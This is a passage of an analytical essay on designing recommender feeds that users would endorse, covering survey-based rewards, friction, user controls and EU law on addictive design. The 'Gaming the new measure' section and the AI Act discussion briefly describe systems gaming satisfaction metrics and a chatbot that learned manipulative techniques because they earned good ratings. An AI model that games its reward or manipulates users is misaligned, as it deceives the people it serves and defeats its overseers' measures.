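Most of the rules above use people's ratings of their evenings, which can miss what they think of how they would change. Initial Nora finds the sign-language lessons dull and gives them the same rating as the activity that would make her angry. But she might be delighted at the thought of becoming someone who can talk to deaf patients, and she would probably be appalled at the thought of spending two hours a night in a rage.

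Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't directly represent people's opinions about how they change, because its reward functions score actions in the world and not changes in the person. They suggest extending the model to include these opinions, which would bring it closer to Christman's view that how a person changes matters as well as the result.

Asking the initial self about the change removes some of its unreasonable vetoes, but not all. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, he may dread becoming someone who trusts the newspapers. A woman raised in a strict sect may be horrified by the person she will later be glad to have become. People sometimes can't appreciate a way of life until they are living it. There may also be no uninfluenced initial self to ask, since the feeds Nora was using a year ago had already partly shaped her tastes.

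So neither self should be able to overrule the other. Initial Nora's horror is a good reason to investigate the feed, and outraged Nora's approval is a reason to take her new values seriously. How she changed should decide between them, and researchers can check this to some extent. They could show her the reports that her feed left out, tell her which posts it selected because they kept her reading, and ask her again after a couple of months without it. If she then says she had badly overestimated the corruption and doesn't miss the anger, her earlier endorsement was worth little. The break isn't a neutral test, though, because time away from the feed may change her too.

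If she still endorses how she spent her evenings, a critic can object to the company's methods but has little basis for denying that her anger is her own. She might have become the same person by working for a year in an anti-corruption office.

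## Designing personalisation that users would endorse

A team building a feed can't guarantee that the feed won't change users' values, but it can build one that takes more account of their considered views than a feed optimised for watch time does. Most of the team's choices involve a trade-off, and few have good evidence behind them.

### Choosing the reward

The team has to decide early which number the system will maximise. Greene and Shmueli describe how Facebook did this for push notifications. Its designers chose to reward the system when people used Facebook and to penalise it for each notification it sent, which kept the volume down. They also chose the features that described each user. Greene and Shmueli object that few if any such choices capture what users would reflectively endorse.

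An obvious repair is to add the user's own judgement. Let $E$ be the engagement that the system predicts for a clip and $S$ the satisfaction it predicts the user would report the next day, both between 0 and 1. With a weight $w$ on satisfaction, a mixed reward is

$$R = (1-w)\,E + w\,S.$$

Changing the weight can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

| Clip | $E$ | $S$ | $R$ if $w = 0.2$ | $R$ if $w = 0.6$ |
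|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours shouting about a fence | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Sign-language lesson | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The lesson ranks above the neighbours once $w$ exceeds about 0.44. No experiment can find the right weight, because it expresses how much a user's later opinion should count relative to what holds her attention now.

The weight can also mislead when satisfaction scores barely differ. Suppose people report being fairly satisfied with almost everything, so that $S$ is 0.55 for the neighbours and 0.60 for the lesson. Even if $w$ is 0.6, the neighbours score 0.69 and the lesson scores 0.56. A company could truthfully say that satisfaction makes up most of its reward while engagement still determined what people saw.

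The team could add other terms, such as a prediction of what the user would ideally want to see or a penalty on preference shift.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey-based reward used on a very large scale. Meta asks people in randomly chosen sessions to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. It reduces the answers to two categories and trains a small model to predict them, using the main ranking model's existing predictions as inputs. It then gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one.

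When Meta's earlier rules of thumb picked out a video as matching a user's interests, surveyed users agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In a trial with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

This is good evidence that a few people's answers can improve a ranking for everyone, but weak evidence about whether users would endorse the result. A video can match Nora's interests perfectly and still keep her up before a shift. Meta doesn't report whether users were glad of the extra engagement. The trial also judged the model partly by survey ratings, which the model had learned to predict.

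Much depends on which question a platform asks its users. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three survey questions on a large social media platform in 18 countries, with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The first asked whether the video matched the user's interests, the second whether it was worth their time, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers, who work at Meta, favour the third because it best predicts whether people come back the next day. Adjusting the ranking to take this measure into account improved engagement and retention in a 14-day test.

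But Nora could answer "very likely" while wishing it weren't true. Asking whether a video was worth her time comes closer to asking whether she endorses having watched it. People's average answers to these two questions correlated at 0.69 for content such as DIY and learning, but at only 0.51 for content such as celebrities and fashion. A company that chooses its survey question by how well it predicts retention may therefore end up measuring engagement again.

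Pinterest's downstream rewards replace clicks with a measure of users' later behaviour rather than their later judgement. The company tested them on 1.5% of its home-feed traffic for three to four weeks. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* treats an increase in total time spent as supporting evidence that engagement quality improved. This measure would count extra time as an improvement even if the user regretted it.

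Survey answers are also scarce. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that people click on fewer than 2% of these, so a million views yield fewer than 100 answers. To keep watch time from outweighing these answers, the Kuaishou team gave them their own small set of parameters in the ranking model. Training then nudges the rest of the model towards ranking videos that satisfied people above videos that didn't.

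To check the questionnaire, Li and colleagues showed that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying. This is somewhat reassuring, but a survey is most useful where its answers differ from what behaviour suggests. Kuaishou also asks its question during the video, after at least seven seconds or half of it, to capture the immediate experience, so Nora would have tapped "Satisfied" at one o'clock.

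Asking users at breakfast about the whole night would come closer to Watson's standard. But one answer would then cover 300 clips, so the system would need answers from many people to learn which clips tend to precede regret. Few studies have examined such long-term effects. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025), which draws on a project with an ongoing base of news readers, found little or no published research on how users' experience of a recommender develops over time.

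People who answer may also differ from people who don't. Both Meta teams reweight the answers to correct for this, and Bakhshi and colleagues do so using age, region and past activity. But reweighting can't fully correct for something the company hasn't measured, such as being too absorbed in the feed to stop and answer.

### Discounting automatic behaviour

Because answers are scarce, clicks and watch time will remain most of the data. Greene and Shmueli suggest that software that can detect nonconscious behaviour could also give it less weight than conscious action. For example, if $a$ is the estimated probability that a swipe was automatic, the system could count it as $1-a$ of a swipe. If $a$ is 0.8 for each of five swipes, together they would count as one.

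One problem is that the discount would also shrink automatic swipes that Nora endorses, such as her half-second dismissal of a quack remedy.

A more serious problem is privacy. To estimate $a$, the company would have to record data such as the rhythm of her swipes, the path of her mouse or her facial expression. The inventor of the mouse-tracking patent proposed using such data to capture *more* of the viewer's attention. A detector that shows when Nora has stopped deliberating also shows when she is easiest to keep engaged. Running it on her phone and sending the company only the discounted totals would reduce this risk, though she would have to trust the company to do so.

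It seems better to weight each signal by how well it predicts what people later say about the same item. Meta's survey model does something similar. It learns how informative the main model's predictions are about people's survey answers, so nobody has to classify a swipe as automatic. However, a poor survey question would produce poor weights.

The team can also change the screen to make clicks a better sign of interest, which requires no closer surveillance. Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018), in *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, asked 578 people to choose a film they would like to watch. Some saw only posters, while others also saw the year, genre and rating. To read more about a film, some had to click and others only had to hover over it. The researchers expected people who already knew the genre to open fewer descriptions of films they wouldn't want, so that each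 opening would be a better sign of interest. They found that such changes can improve implicit feedback without spoiling the experience. However, they judged the quality of the feedback by how much people wanted to see the film right then, so they measured taste rather than endorsement.

### Pauses and stopping points

Interfaces can also give people a moment to decide. Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", which interrupts the flow of an interface so that people notice what they are doing. They hope it will help people recognise when their values are shifting and decide whether to endorse the change. In a feed, the friction might be a pause before the next clip, a page that ends, or a question at midnight.

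We can use the model with two decision-makers to estimate how much a pause could matter. In the moreish version of the feed, users watched 8 items per session and their planning side got a utility of 2. Suppose a pause lets the planning side decide in half the cases where impulse would otherwise have kept the user watching. The probability $p$ of carrying on regardless then falls from 0.75 to 0.375, sessions shrink to 5.6 items, and the planning side's utility rises to 4.4. This assumes that the pause itself has no downside for the user, which won't be true if it interrupts her every thirty seconds.

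Buijsman and colleagues say that more empirical work is needed on whether such friction supports reflection. It could easily fail, since people dismiss cookie banners without reading them, and Nora might learn to tap "Keep watching" as automatically as she swipes. Rare pauses at times she chose would probably work better than frequent ones at times the company chose. The time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment reduced use, but they were much stronger than a reminder.

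A pause would suit chat assistants too. An assistant could offer to hold Nora's midnight message to her ward manager until breakfast. She could refuse, but she would at least have considered sending it later.

Buijsman and colleagues point out that if a system's values differ greatly from the user's, consciously assessing every small shift would be too much work. They therefore also want systems to adapt to each user's values. This is sensible when the user states her values, but inferring them from her clicks brings back the original problem.

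### Telling the feed what you want

Greene and colleagues ask whether users could help decide what the system rewards. Nora could set the weight $w$ herself, or state a goal in advance, such as half an hour of sign language and nothing after midnight. Telling the system in words what she wants may work better than training it with approval and disapproval. Greene and colleagues note that attempts to have ordinary people train software with such feedback have had mixed results, often because people mean the feedback as a message and the software treats it as a reward to maximise.

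Instagram's Your Algorithm is a simple control of this kind. It shows users the topics the system has inferred they like and lets them type in topics they want to see more or less of. Social Media Today's *Instagram expands Your Algorithm tool to Explore* reports that a change in one part of the app carries over to others. Instagram began testing the tool on Reels, its short-video feed, in October 2025. When it opened the tool to all English-speaking users, it also gave them a way to state a rather loose goal in advance. It invited them to choose three top interests for 2026, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram Rolls Out Algorithm Control Option to All English-Speaking Users*.

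Instagram's topic control reached the main feed on 10 June 2026. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, points out that users still can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Choosing topics also doesn't let users set how much they see or when, so Nora could ask for sign language, get three hours of it, and be just as tired at work.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gives a reason for the change that resembles Greene and Shmueli's complaint. He writes that as recommendations took over the feed, choosing whom to follow stopped working as a way to shape it, and "the conversation with the system became one-sided". Ratnam (2026), in *Instagram is testing new ways to let users control their algorithm*, describes plans to make the controls easier to reach. Users might pull down on the home feed, swipe up from a Reel, or press a button below it for more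 or fewer videos like it. Some of these are only ideas so far. They would make steering easier, but a button pressed under a clip at one in the morning records what Nora wants at that moment. The typed list is better suited to a time when she can think calmly about what she wants.

Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* predicts that people won't use the control and argues that Meta is betting on this, but it gives no usage figures. The prediction may be right for a setting that people have to find themselves, but in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, most people who were offered time limits set them, with a survey to guide them. So a platform that wants people to use its controls should ask them directly, perhaps once a month. It also shouldn't assume that people who ignore the controls approve of the default.

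Even willing users find it hard to describe the feed they want. Someone who writes "no politics" may not have considered whether a nurses' strike counts. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an interview that helps people find such gaps before a language model builds their feed. In an online study on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users, participants significantly preferred the resulting feeds to ones based on descriptions they had written unaided.

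People also need to see whether their instructions worked. *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes a Bluesky tool that turns users' actions into explicit preferences and ranks posts by fixed rules that users can inspect. Ten people compared three versions with increasing numbers of controls. They used broad controls to set a direction, actions on individual posts to refine the results, and filters to remove content. More controls didn't necessarily feel like more effort, and whether people could check and repair the result mattered more. The sample is very small, but the finding fits the complaints of the Douyin users whose swipes didn't change their feeds.

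These studies show that people prefer some ways of building a feed to others, but not whether they keep using their preferred feeds for months or regret less of the time they spend on them.

### Profiles that people recognise

Suppose Nora watches forty videos about debt because her brother owes her money, and the system infers that she is interested in personal finance. Greene and Shmueli would say that the profile lacks narrative accuracy, which they define as how well the data a system uses about a person and the recommendations it makes fit her own account of herself. They propose asking users questions of the form "You did XYZ, but did you mean ABC?" Nora could reply that she was worried about her brother, and the system could stop treating debt as one of her interests.

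Greene and Shmueli use two ideas from the philosopher Miranda Fricker to explain what goes wrong without such questions. A platform commits testimonial injustice if bias leads it to give a user's account too little credibility, for example by offering a button for rejecting recommendations and then ignoring her when she uses it. It commits hermeneutical injustice if it lacks the concepts to make sense of what she was doing, for example because it has a category for "finance" but none for "worried about a relative". "Injustice" is a strong word for recommending an unwanted video about mortgages, and it fits better where recommendations affect whom people date or which jobs they see.

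Instagram's list of topics meets part of this demand by letting people see and correct some of what the system has inferred, but it doesn't ask them what their behaviour meant.

People's accounts of themselves can also be wrong. Nora may sincerely say she is asleep by midnight when she is often up later. Greene and Shmueli accept that a self-narrative must be at least minimally coherent with reality, so a good system would show her the record of her late nights, let her comment on it, and keep both. But her comments may reveal more than the record does. If she explains why she watched videos about debt, the company learns something about her family that her clicks didn't disclose, so it should let her decline to answer and let her delete what she has told it.

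Narrative accuracy is more useful for judging whether a system understands someone than whether it has changed her. After a year on the outrage feed, Nora would describe herself as someone who cares about corruption, and her profile would match that description. Greene and Shmueli also offer no scale for measuring narrative accuracy, so a team could not yet include it in a reward.

### Simulated people before real ones

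Before trying a new reward on millions of users, a team can test it in a simulator, where a learning system interacts with simulated users. Greene and colleagues recommend starting this way. Researchers can change the reward, run the system for the equivalent of years and look for signs of addiction or manipulation, at almost no cost and without experimenting on anyone. The most detailed version is a "digital twin", a model of an actual user that combines records of her behaviour with simulated interactions.

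A simulated user has only the reactions that its makers or its data gave it. A twin built from Nora's viewing history might correctly predict that she will still be watching at two, but her history is the same whether or not she is glad she watched. The twin therefore can't show what she endorses unless someone has asked her. It may also fail when the feed changes, because its data came from the old one. So a bad result in a simulator is more informative than a good one. If a system learns to hook simple simulated users, the team has a reason to redesign it, but a system that doesn't hook them could still hook real people, who may have weaknesses that the simulator left out.

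Simulators can also help a company manipulate people. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that a platform could use digital twins to improve its control over users while collecting less data about them. Dezfouli and colleagues similarly trained their adversary on simulated people.

After the simulator, Greene and colleagues recommend a sandbox, a controlled copy of the platform with a limited number of real users who have consented. Because harms may be subtle and each sandbox small, they suggest pooling results from several sandboxes, as medical researchers do with trials at different hospitals.

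Outside researchers can already do something close to this on Bluesky. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed of academic papers whose system can randomly assign users to different algorithms and save what the other algorithms would have recommended. The researchers don't need the platform's cooperation, but they do need to build a feed that people want to use. Users who seek out academic papers are also unlike people who watch clips in bed, so a result from one group may not hold for the other.

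### When the user has chosen the goal

Health apps can use the same kind of algorithm as a feed and be much less objectionable. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) combines contextual bandits with language models to tailor messages that encourage people to exercise. Suppose Nora installs an app like this because she wants to walk more. She chose the goal, she knows the app is designed to change her behaviour, and the steps it counts roughly measure what she wants. If the app gets her to walk to work, it has induced behaviour she endorsed in advance.

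Experimentation is less troubling here too. Greene and colleagues compare a platform's random exploration to giving sham surgery or sugar pills to an unlucky few. Nora's app also explores, but she can agree to that when she signs up. Researchers evaluated one such app, HeartSteps, in a micro-randomised trial. In this design, the software repeatedly randomises whether each person gets a suggestion, and researchers compare what people do after a suggestion with what they do without one. A feed could test pauses the same way, inserting them at random moments for users who had agreed to the test and recording who stopped.

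Medicine also has safeguards that platforms mostly lack. Greene and colleagues list informed consent, ethics review, professional bodies that can punish their members, and laws that let patients sue for negligence. They argue that a reward function in medicine would have to include some measure of the patient's well-being, whereas a commercial platform's reward only has to serve the company. A step-counting app from an ordinary software company may have few of these safeguards, even if it is called a health app.

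Nora agreed to the goal, but not to every method the app might use to reach it. If the app learns that she walks furthest after messages that make her feel guilty, it will send more of them, which she never agreed to. Greene and colleagues cite a proposal to use reinforcement learning on phones to influence people's biases about their own abilities. A user might welcome this if someone explained it, but "help me walk more" doesn't cover it. Consent can also go out of date. If Nora sprains her ankle, steps become a poor goal, but the app will keep optimising for them unless it asks her again.

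A feed's designers could borrow the better parts of this arrangement. They could ask Nora what she wants from the feed, reward the system for providing it, show her which methods the system has learned to use, and ask her again every few months. This would work best for people who come with a purpose, but many people open a feed to see what turns up, and they may want nothing more definite than a pleasant half hour.

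### Gaming the new measure

Endorsement could soon become another metric that systems learn to inflate. Greene and colleagues discuss the general problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. A system rewarded when users say they are satisfied might learn to favour clips that briefly put people in a generous mood. It might also drive away users who complain, or make the rest easier to please.

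The best protection is to keep one measure out of the reward. An independent group could question a random sample of users at breakfast, including people who had recently stopped using the app, and never share the answers with the learning system. If satisfaction inside the app rose by 5% while the breakfast answers stayed flat, the team would know that the system had learned to raise the score without improving users' evenings. The company would also have to avoid using the breakfast answers to choose between rankings, because repeatedly selecting on them would turn them into a target too.

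This makes simpler tricks easier to catch, but it doesn't protect against a feed that changes what people value, since those people will sincerely give favourable answers at breakfast too.

### Whose better self, and who pays

Another objection is that designers would impose their own idea of a better self on users. Greene and Shmueli are open to this objection because they rank some web searches as inherently more worthy than others. A team that shared this view might fill Nora's feed with documentaries she admires but never wants to watch.

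But rewarding clicks also imposes a choice on users, one that suits the company. It is better to let users choose wherever they are willing to. If Nora sets a high weight on engagement on a Sunday, knowing what it does to her evenings, the system should give her the silly videos. For people who set nothing, somebody has to pick a default. In *AI-powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy*, del Valle and Lara (2023) use value-sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology, to work out what competence and authenticity would require of a recommender. Their recommender is speculative, so users haven't had a chance to disagree with it. A default would have more authority if designers tested it on a sample of informed users and changed it when those users objected.

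The hardest obstacle to personalisation that users would endorse is that it may reduce profit. The surveys at Meta and Kuaishou did little financial harm, since Meta's engagement rose and Kuaishou's team reports significant business gains. But companies tend to keep and publicise profitable changes, so these cases don't show that endorsement and profit usually go together. Replacing content that bores people may increase both, while replacing content they can't stop looking at may increase endorsement but reduce profit.

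In the example, the pause makes users better off but shortens sessions by 30%, and advertising revenue might fall in proportion. Some users might stay longer as customers or pay for the calmer feed, but participants in Khambatta and colleagues' study offered only a little extra, hypothetically, for recommendations fitted to their ideals. A company that depends on advertising will probably remove such an effective pause unless enough users pay for it or the law requires it.

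## What European law requires

Several European laws restrict how a company may collect data about its users, design what they see and try to influence them, but none yet requires a feed to pause before the next clip. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms, and the AI Act bans some manipulative uses of artificial intelligence. In November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a Digital Fairness Act with rules on addictive design. A critic who has shown that users would disown what a feed gets them to do still has to bring that complaint under one of these laws, which often fit it poorly.

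### Consent to the use of data

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for using someone's personal data. One ground is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative act. Greene and colleagues cite the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data regulators. The Board stated in 2020 that scrolling or swiping through a page does not count as a clear affirmative act, partly because these movements are hard to distinguish from the user's other actions.

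The law doesn't count Nora's swipe to the next clip as agreement to anything. But if the company has a legal ground for recording the swipe, it can still use it in her feed as a sign of what she wants to see.

The consent is also limited to the use of data and doesn't cover the influence that follows. Suppose Nora reads the whole privacy notice on a calm Sunday and ticks the box. She has agreed that the company may use her viewing history to personalise her feed, but not that it may keep her up until two in the morning. The company couldn't have warned her about this in detail, because the system hadn't yet learned how to do it. Greene and colleagues argue that people can't meaningfully consent to forming a habit through conditioning they aren't aware of.

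A company may not need consent to use people's data. Greene and colleagues point out that it can instead claim that it needs the data to fulfil a contract or pursue its own legitimate interests, as Facebook did. But in July 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that Meta's legitimate interests did not justify using people's data for personalised advertising without their consent. The court also doubted that a social network needs to personalise content to provide its service.

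### How adaptive systems slip past the GDPR

The GDPR requires companies to specify why they are collecting data before they collect it. Greene and colleagues think reinforcement learning makes this difficult. A system that explores chooses what to show as it goes along, partly at random, and those choices determine what data it collects. The company can also store old interactions and later use them to train a different system for a task nobody had in mind when Nora watched the clips.

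A company could answer that its purpose is to improve the algorithm, and ask for consent to that. But Greene and colleagues argue that an algorithm "improves" by earning more reward, which it may do by learning to deceive or manipulate people. The Board's predecessor also advised in 2013 that a purpose such as improving users' experience is usually too vague. The rule may therefore be stronger than it looks, if regulators enforce it.

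Data minimisation, the rule that a company may use only the data it needs for its purpose, has a similar weakness. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of data, because each interaction depends on the one before and most feedback shows only what didn't work. A company can therefore argue that it needs nearly everything. Greene and colleagues also doubt that a sequence of interactions counts as personal data. Their doubt seems too pessimistic for most feeds, since the company links the sequence to a user's account.

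The GDPR also gives people a right to human review of some automated decisions. Greene and colleagues object that when a system keeps learning from live users, people may be able to review its decisions only after the harm is done. In any case, the right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. Choosing Nora's next clip almost certainly doesn't qualify, although 300 such choices may add up to a lost night's sleep.

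Companies must assess risky uses of data before they start, and these assessments could in principle identify a cumulative effect like this. But companies don't have to publish the results, and Greene and colleagues add that the people most vulnerable to manipulation might not understand them anyway.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 and comes much closer to the charge against personalised systems. It prohibits a practice only if all of the following are true:

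1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
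5. This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that distort behaviour in harmful ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban applies even if the technique isn't hidden, but ordinary tiredness is not one of the listed sources of vulnerability.

The Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to the guidelines, a ban applies only if there is a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its seriousness depends partly on how long it lasts, whether people can recover from it and whether smaller effects accumulate.

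Under the guidelines, a system can also manipulate people without anyone intending it to. For instance, it may learn manipulative techniques because they earn good ratings in training, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment did. Otherwise, a company using reinforcement learning could escape the ban by not checking what its system had learned. But this interpretation is in some tension with the word "purposefully" in the Act, which a court might read more strictly.

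Lawful persuasion is transparent and respects people's autonomy. The guidelines treat personalised recommendations as persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users have controls. The table applies the test to the gaze-altering advert and an ordinary feed ranked by predicted engagement.

| Element | The gaze-altering advert | The engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Only if software learned where to point the eyes. A designer with a heat map is outside the Act | Yes, if the ranking comes from a trained model |
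| Technique | Arguable. Viewers see the face but may not know that it directs their attention | Hard to show if the company explains the ranking, and easier if it conceals that it exploits a weakness |
| Impaired decision | Doubtful. A buyer can still read the price and think it over | Possible late at night, but difficult to measure |
| Decision not otherwise taken | Yes for some buyers, if sales rose | Yes for some viewing, judging by experiments that changed people's feeds |
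| Significant harm | Not from a pair of shoes. Possibly from a ruinous loan | Not for most users. Possibly for someone with an eating disorder whose feed fills with weight-loss clips |

Both would usually fall outside the ban, mainly because they do no significant harm. Nora's case is slightly stronger than most because harm to other people also counts. If the feed regularly kept nurses up before shifts and they made dangerous mistakes, the harm to patients would be relevant. But a prosecutor would have to show that the ranking contributed to a nurse's tiredness and that the tiredness led to a particular kind of error. The nurse's own choice to keep watching would be part of that chain of causes.

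The fourth element depends on what someone would have done without the technique, so it concerns induced behaviour, not endorsement. The requirement of an impaired decision is closer to a test of what a person would approve of, but someone can make a fully informed decision to watch another clip and still disapprove of that decision later.

### What the Digital Services Act asks of platforms

The DSA's rule on manipulation is broader and doesn't require harm. Article 25 forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Commission applied it to X in December 2025, objecting that the site sold blue ticks that suggested it had verified the accounts. This was one of several breaches behind the first fine under the DSA, which Computer Weekly puts at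 £104 million.

However, the rule has a large exception for practices that fall under the GDPR or the EU's existing directive on unfair commercial practices. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes this as a deliberate gap in the DSA.

Article 27 also requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options for changing them. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to work out things like a person's interests.

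The information and choice these duties give Nora may not be what she needs. She can read that viewing time affects her feed without learning that the system shows her rescued dogs when she is tired. A feed without profiling might end her late nights but also remove the sign-language clips. She would probably prefer a personalised feed that stops at midnight, which Article 38 doesn't require.

Very large platforms also have a duty that doesn't depend on users' choices. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess the systemic risks of their services and mitigate those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The risks include serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being, and platforms must consider how their recommenders contribute. The Commission's recent cases are based on this duty.

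### The cases against TikTok and Meta

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaches the DSA. A company can reply to a preliminary finding before the Commission decides. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission argues that these features constantly reward users with new content, which feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts their brains into "autopilot mode". It also finds that TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

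The Commission was not satisfied with TikTok's screen-time tools because they are easy to dismiss and add little friction. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll after a time, introduce effective breaks (including at night), and adapt its recommender. In a statement to Stokel-Walker for *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

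The Commission's point about "autopilot" is weak if it means only that people scroll automatically, because they can endorse what they do automatically. The signs of compulsive use are better evidence, but someone who opens an app forty times a day may be unable to stop or may be arranging a wedding. Asking users would help to distinguish these cases.

The Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram on 10 July. It wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective screen-time breaks and make its recommenders less driven by engagement (Erkul Dayanç, 2026, *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act*). Meta disagreed, saying the findings don't properly reflect the steps it has taken to protect teenagers, such as the special accounts Instagram introduced for them in 2024 (Radio Svoboda, *Єврокомісія попередньо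 встановила, що соцмережі Meta «викликають звикання» й порушують закони ЄС*). That reply addresses only part of the case, which also concerns vulnerable adults.

A second preliminary finding against TikTok's recommender followed on 6 November. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed responds to someone's interest in a topic such as sadness or body image by showing more and more of the same. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission stresses the risk to minors and vulnerable adults. The complaint is about the sequence of videos, since each may be harmless by itself. The DSA can therefore cover harm from a sequence, which the GDPR's right to human review misses.

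Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines TikTok's risk report for 2025. In the report, TikTok accepts that repeated viewing of some content may harm people even if every video follows the rules. It describes a model that avoids recommending a series of similar videos on such themes, but gives no figure for how much repetition the model allows. TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, relying partly on the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that the number of removals can't show whether a user still gets a fifth permitted video on the same sad theme. This objection is strong because it doesn't depend on any view about addiction.

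The November finding also comes closer than the others to addressing endorsement. According to Report's *TikTok's algorithms deemed dangerous to mental health of EU users* (2026), which reproduces much of the Commission's announcement, the Commission found that the feed prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something. Pressing "not interested" may therefore not be enough to change the feed, as some Douyin users in Li and colleagues' study found. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences and stop using viewing time to choose recommendations.

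TikTok should clearly give the button more weight than viewing time when the two conflict. It is less clear that TikTok should discard viewing time altogether, since it may still help to predict what people are later glad to have watched. A user in a dark mood might also ask for more videos about loneliness, and following her request would lead her down the same rabbit hole.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (2026).

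Mbioh criticises European law for treating platforms as mere tools for users' intentions. That criticism fits the consent rules better than this case, because the Commission describes a loop in which the user's behaviour and the system's response strengthen each other, and it holds the platform responsible for its part.

By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no final decision on any of these findings. If it confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and the companies can challenge its decisions in court. Isola told Stokel-Walker that the process had taken a year or more after earlier findings. A case can also end in a settlement, as it did in August 2024, when TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded users of its TikTok Lite app for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission had worried that the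 scheme was addictive, but closed the case without deciding whether TikTok had broken the law.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which is meant to protect minors online, in September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law yet. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply 12 months after entering into force.

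The proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend a ban like that in Article 25 of the DSA to every business with an online interface, closing the gap that the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes. The Commission could add to a list of designs that are unfair in all circumstances. The proposal would also make clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A design could therefore count as unfair because it distorts Nora's decision to keep watching, even though she buys nothing.

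The proposal also defines vulnerability more broadly than the AI Act, including any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair someone's judgement. A bereaved user would probably qualify. Nora at two in the morning might, although a court could decide that ordinary tiredness isn't grave enough.

The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that users would be able to disable features such as endless scrolling, which would be the main new right on addictive design. A breach of the proposal's digital fairness rules would be unfair in itself, so an authority would not have to show that the practice was likely to distort the average consumer's decision, as National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* points out. This would make cases much easier to prove, because showing that a design changed people's decisions is difficult even for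 researchers with access to a platform.

Several members of the European Parliament think an off switch is too weak. Kathleen Van Brempt objects that it leaves responsibility with users while the design undermines their choice. Her Social Democratic group wants addictive features to be off until a user explicitly consents, and recommendations to be non-personalised by default.

Van Brempt's objection is convincing for people like Nora, who would have to find the setting and leave it alone at midnight. Turning endless scrolling off by default would also respect users who like it, as they could turn it on once and keep it. But it wouldn't guarantee that users reflect on the choice, because platforms could ask for consent just as someone wants the next clip. The result would depend on when and how often platforms were allowed to ask. The case for making every feed impersonal by default is weaker,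 since many people endorse much of what they see in personalised feeds.

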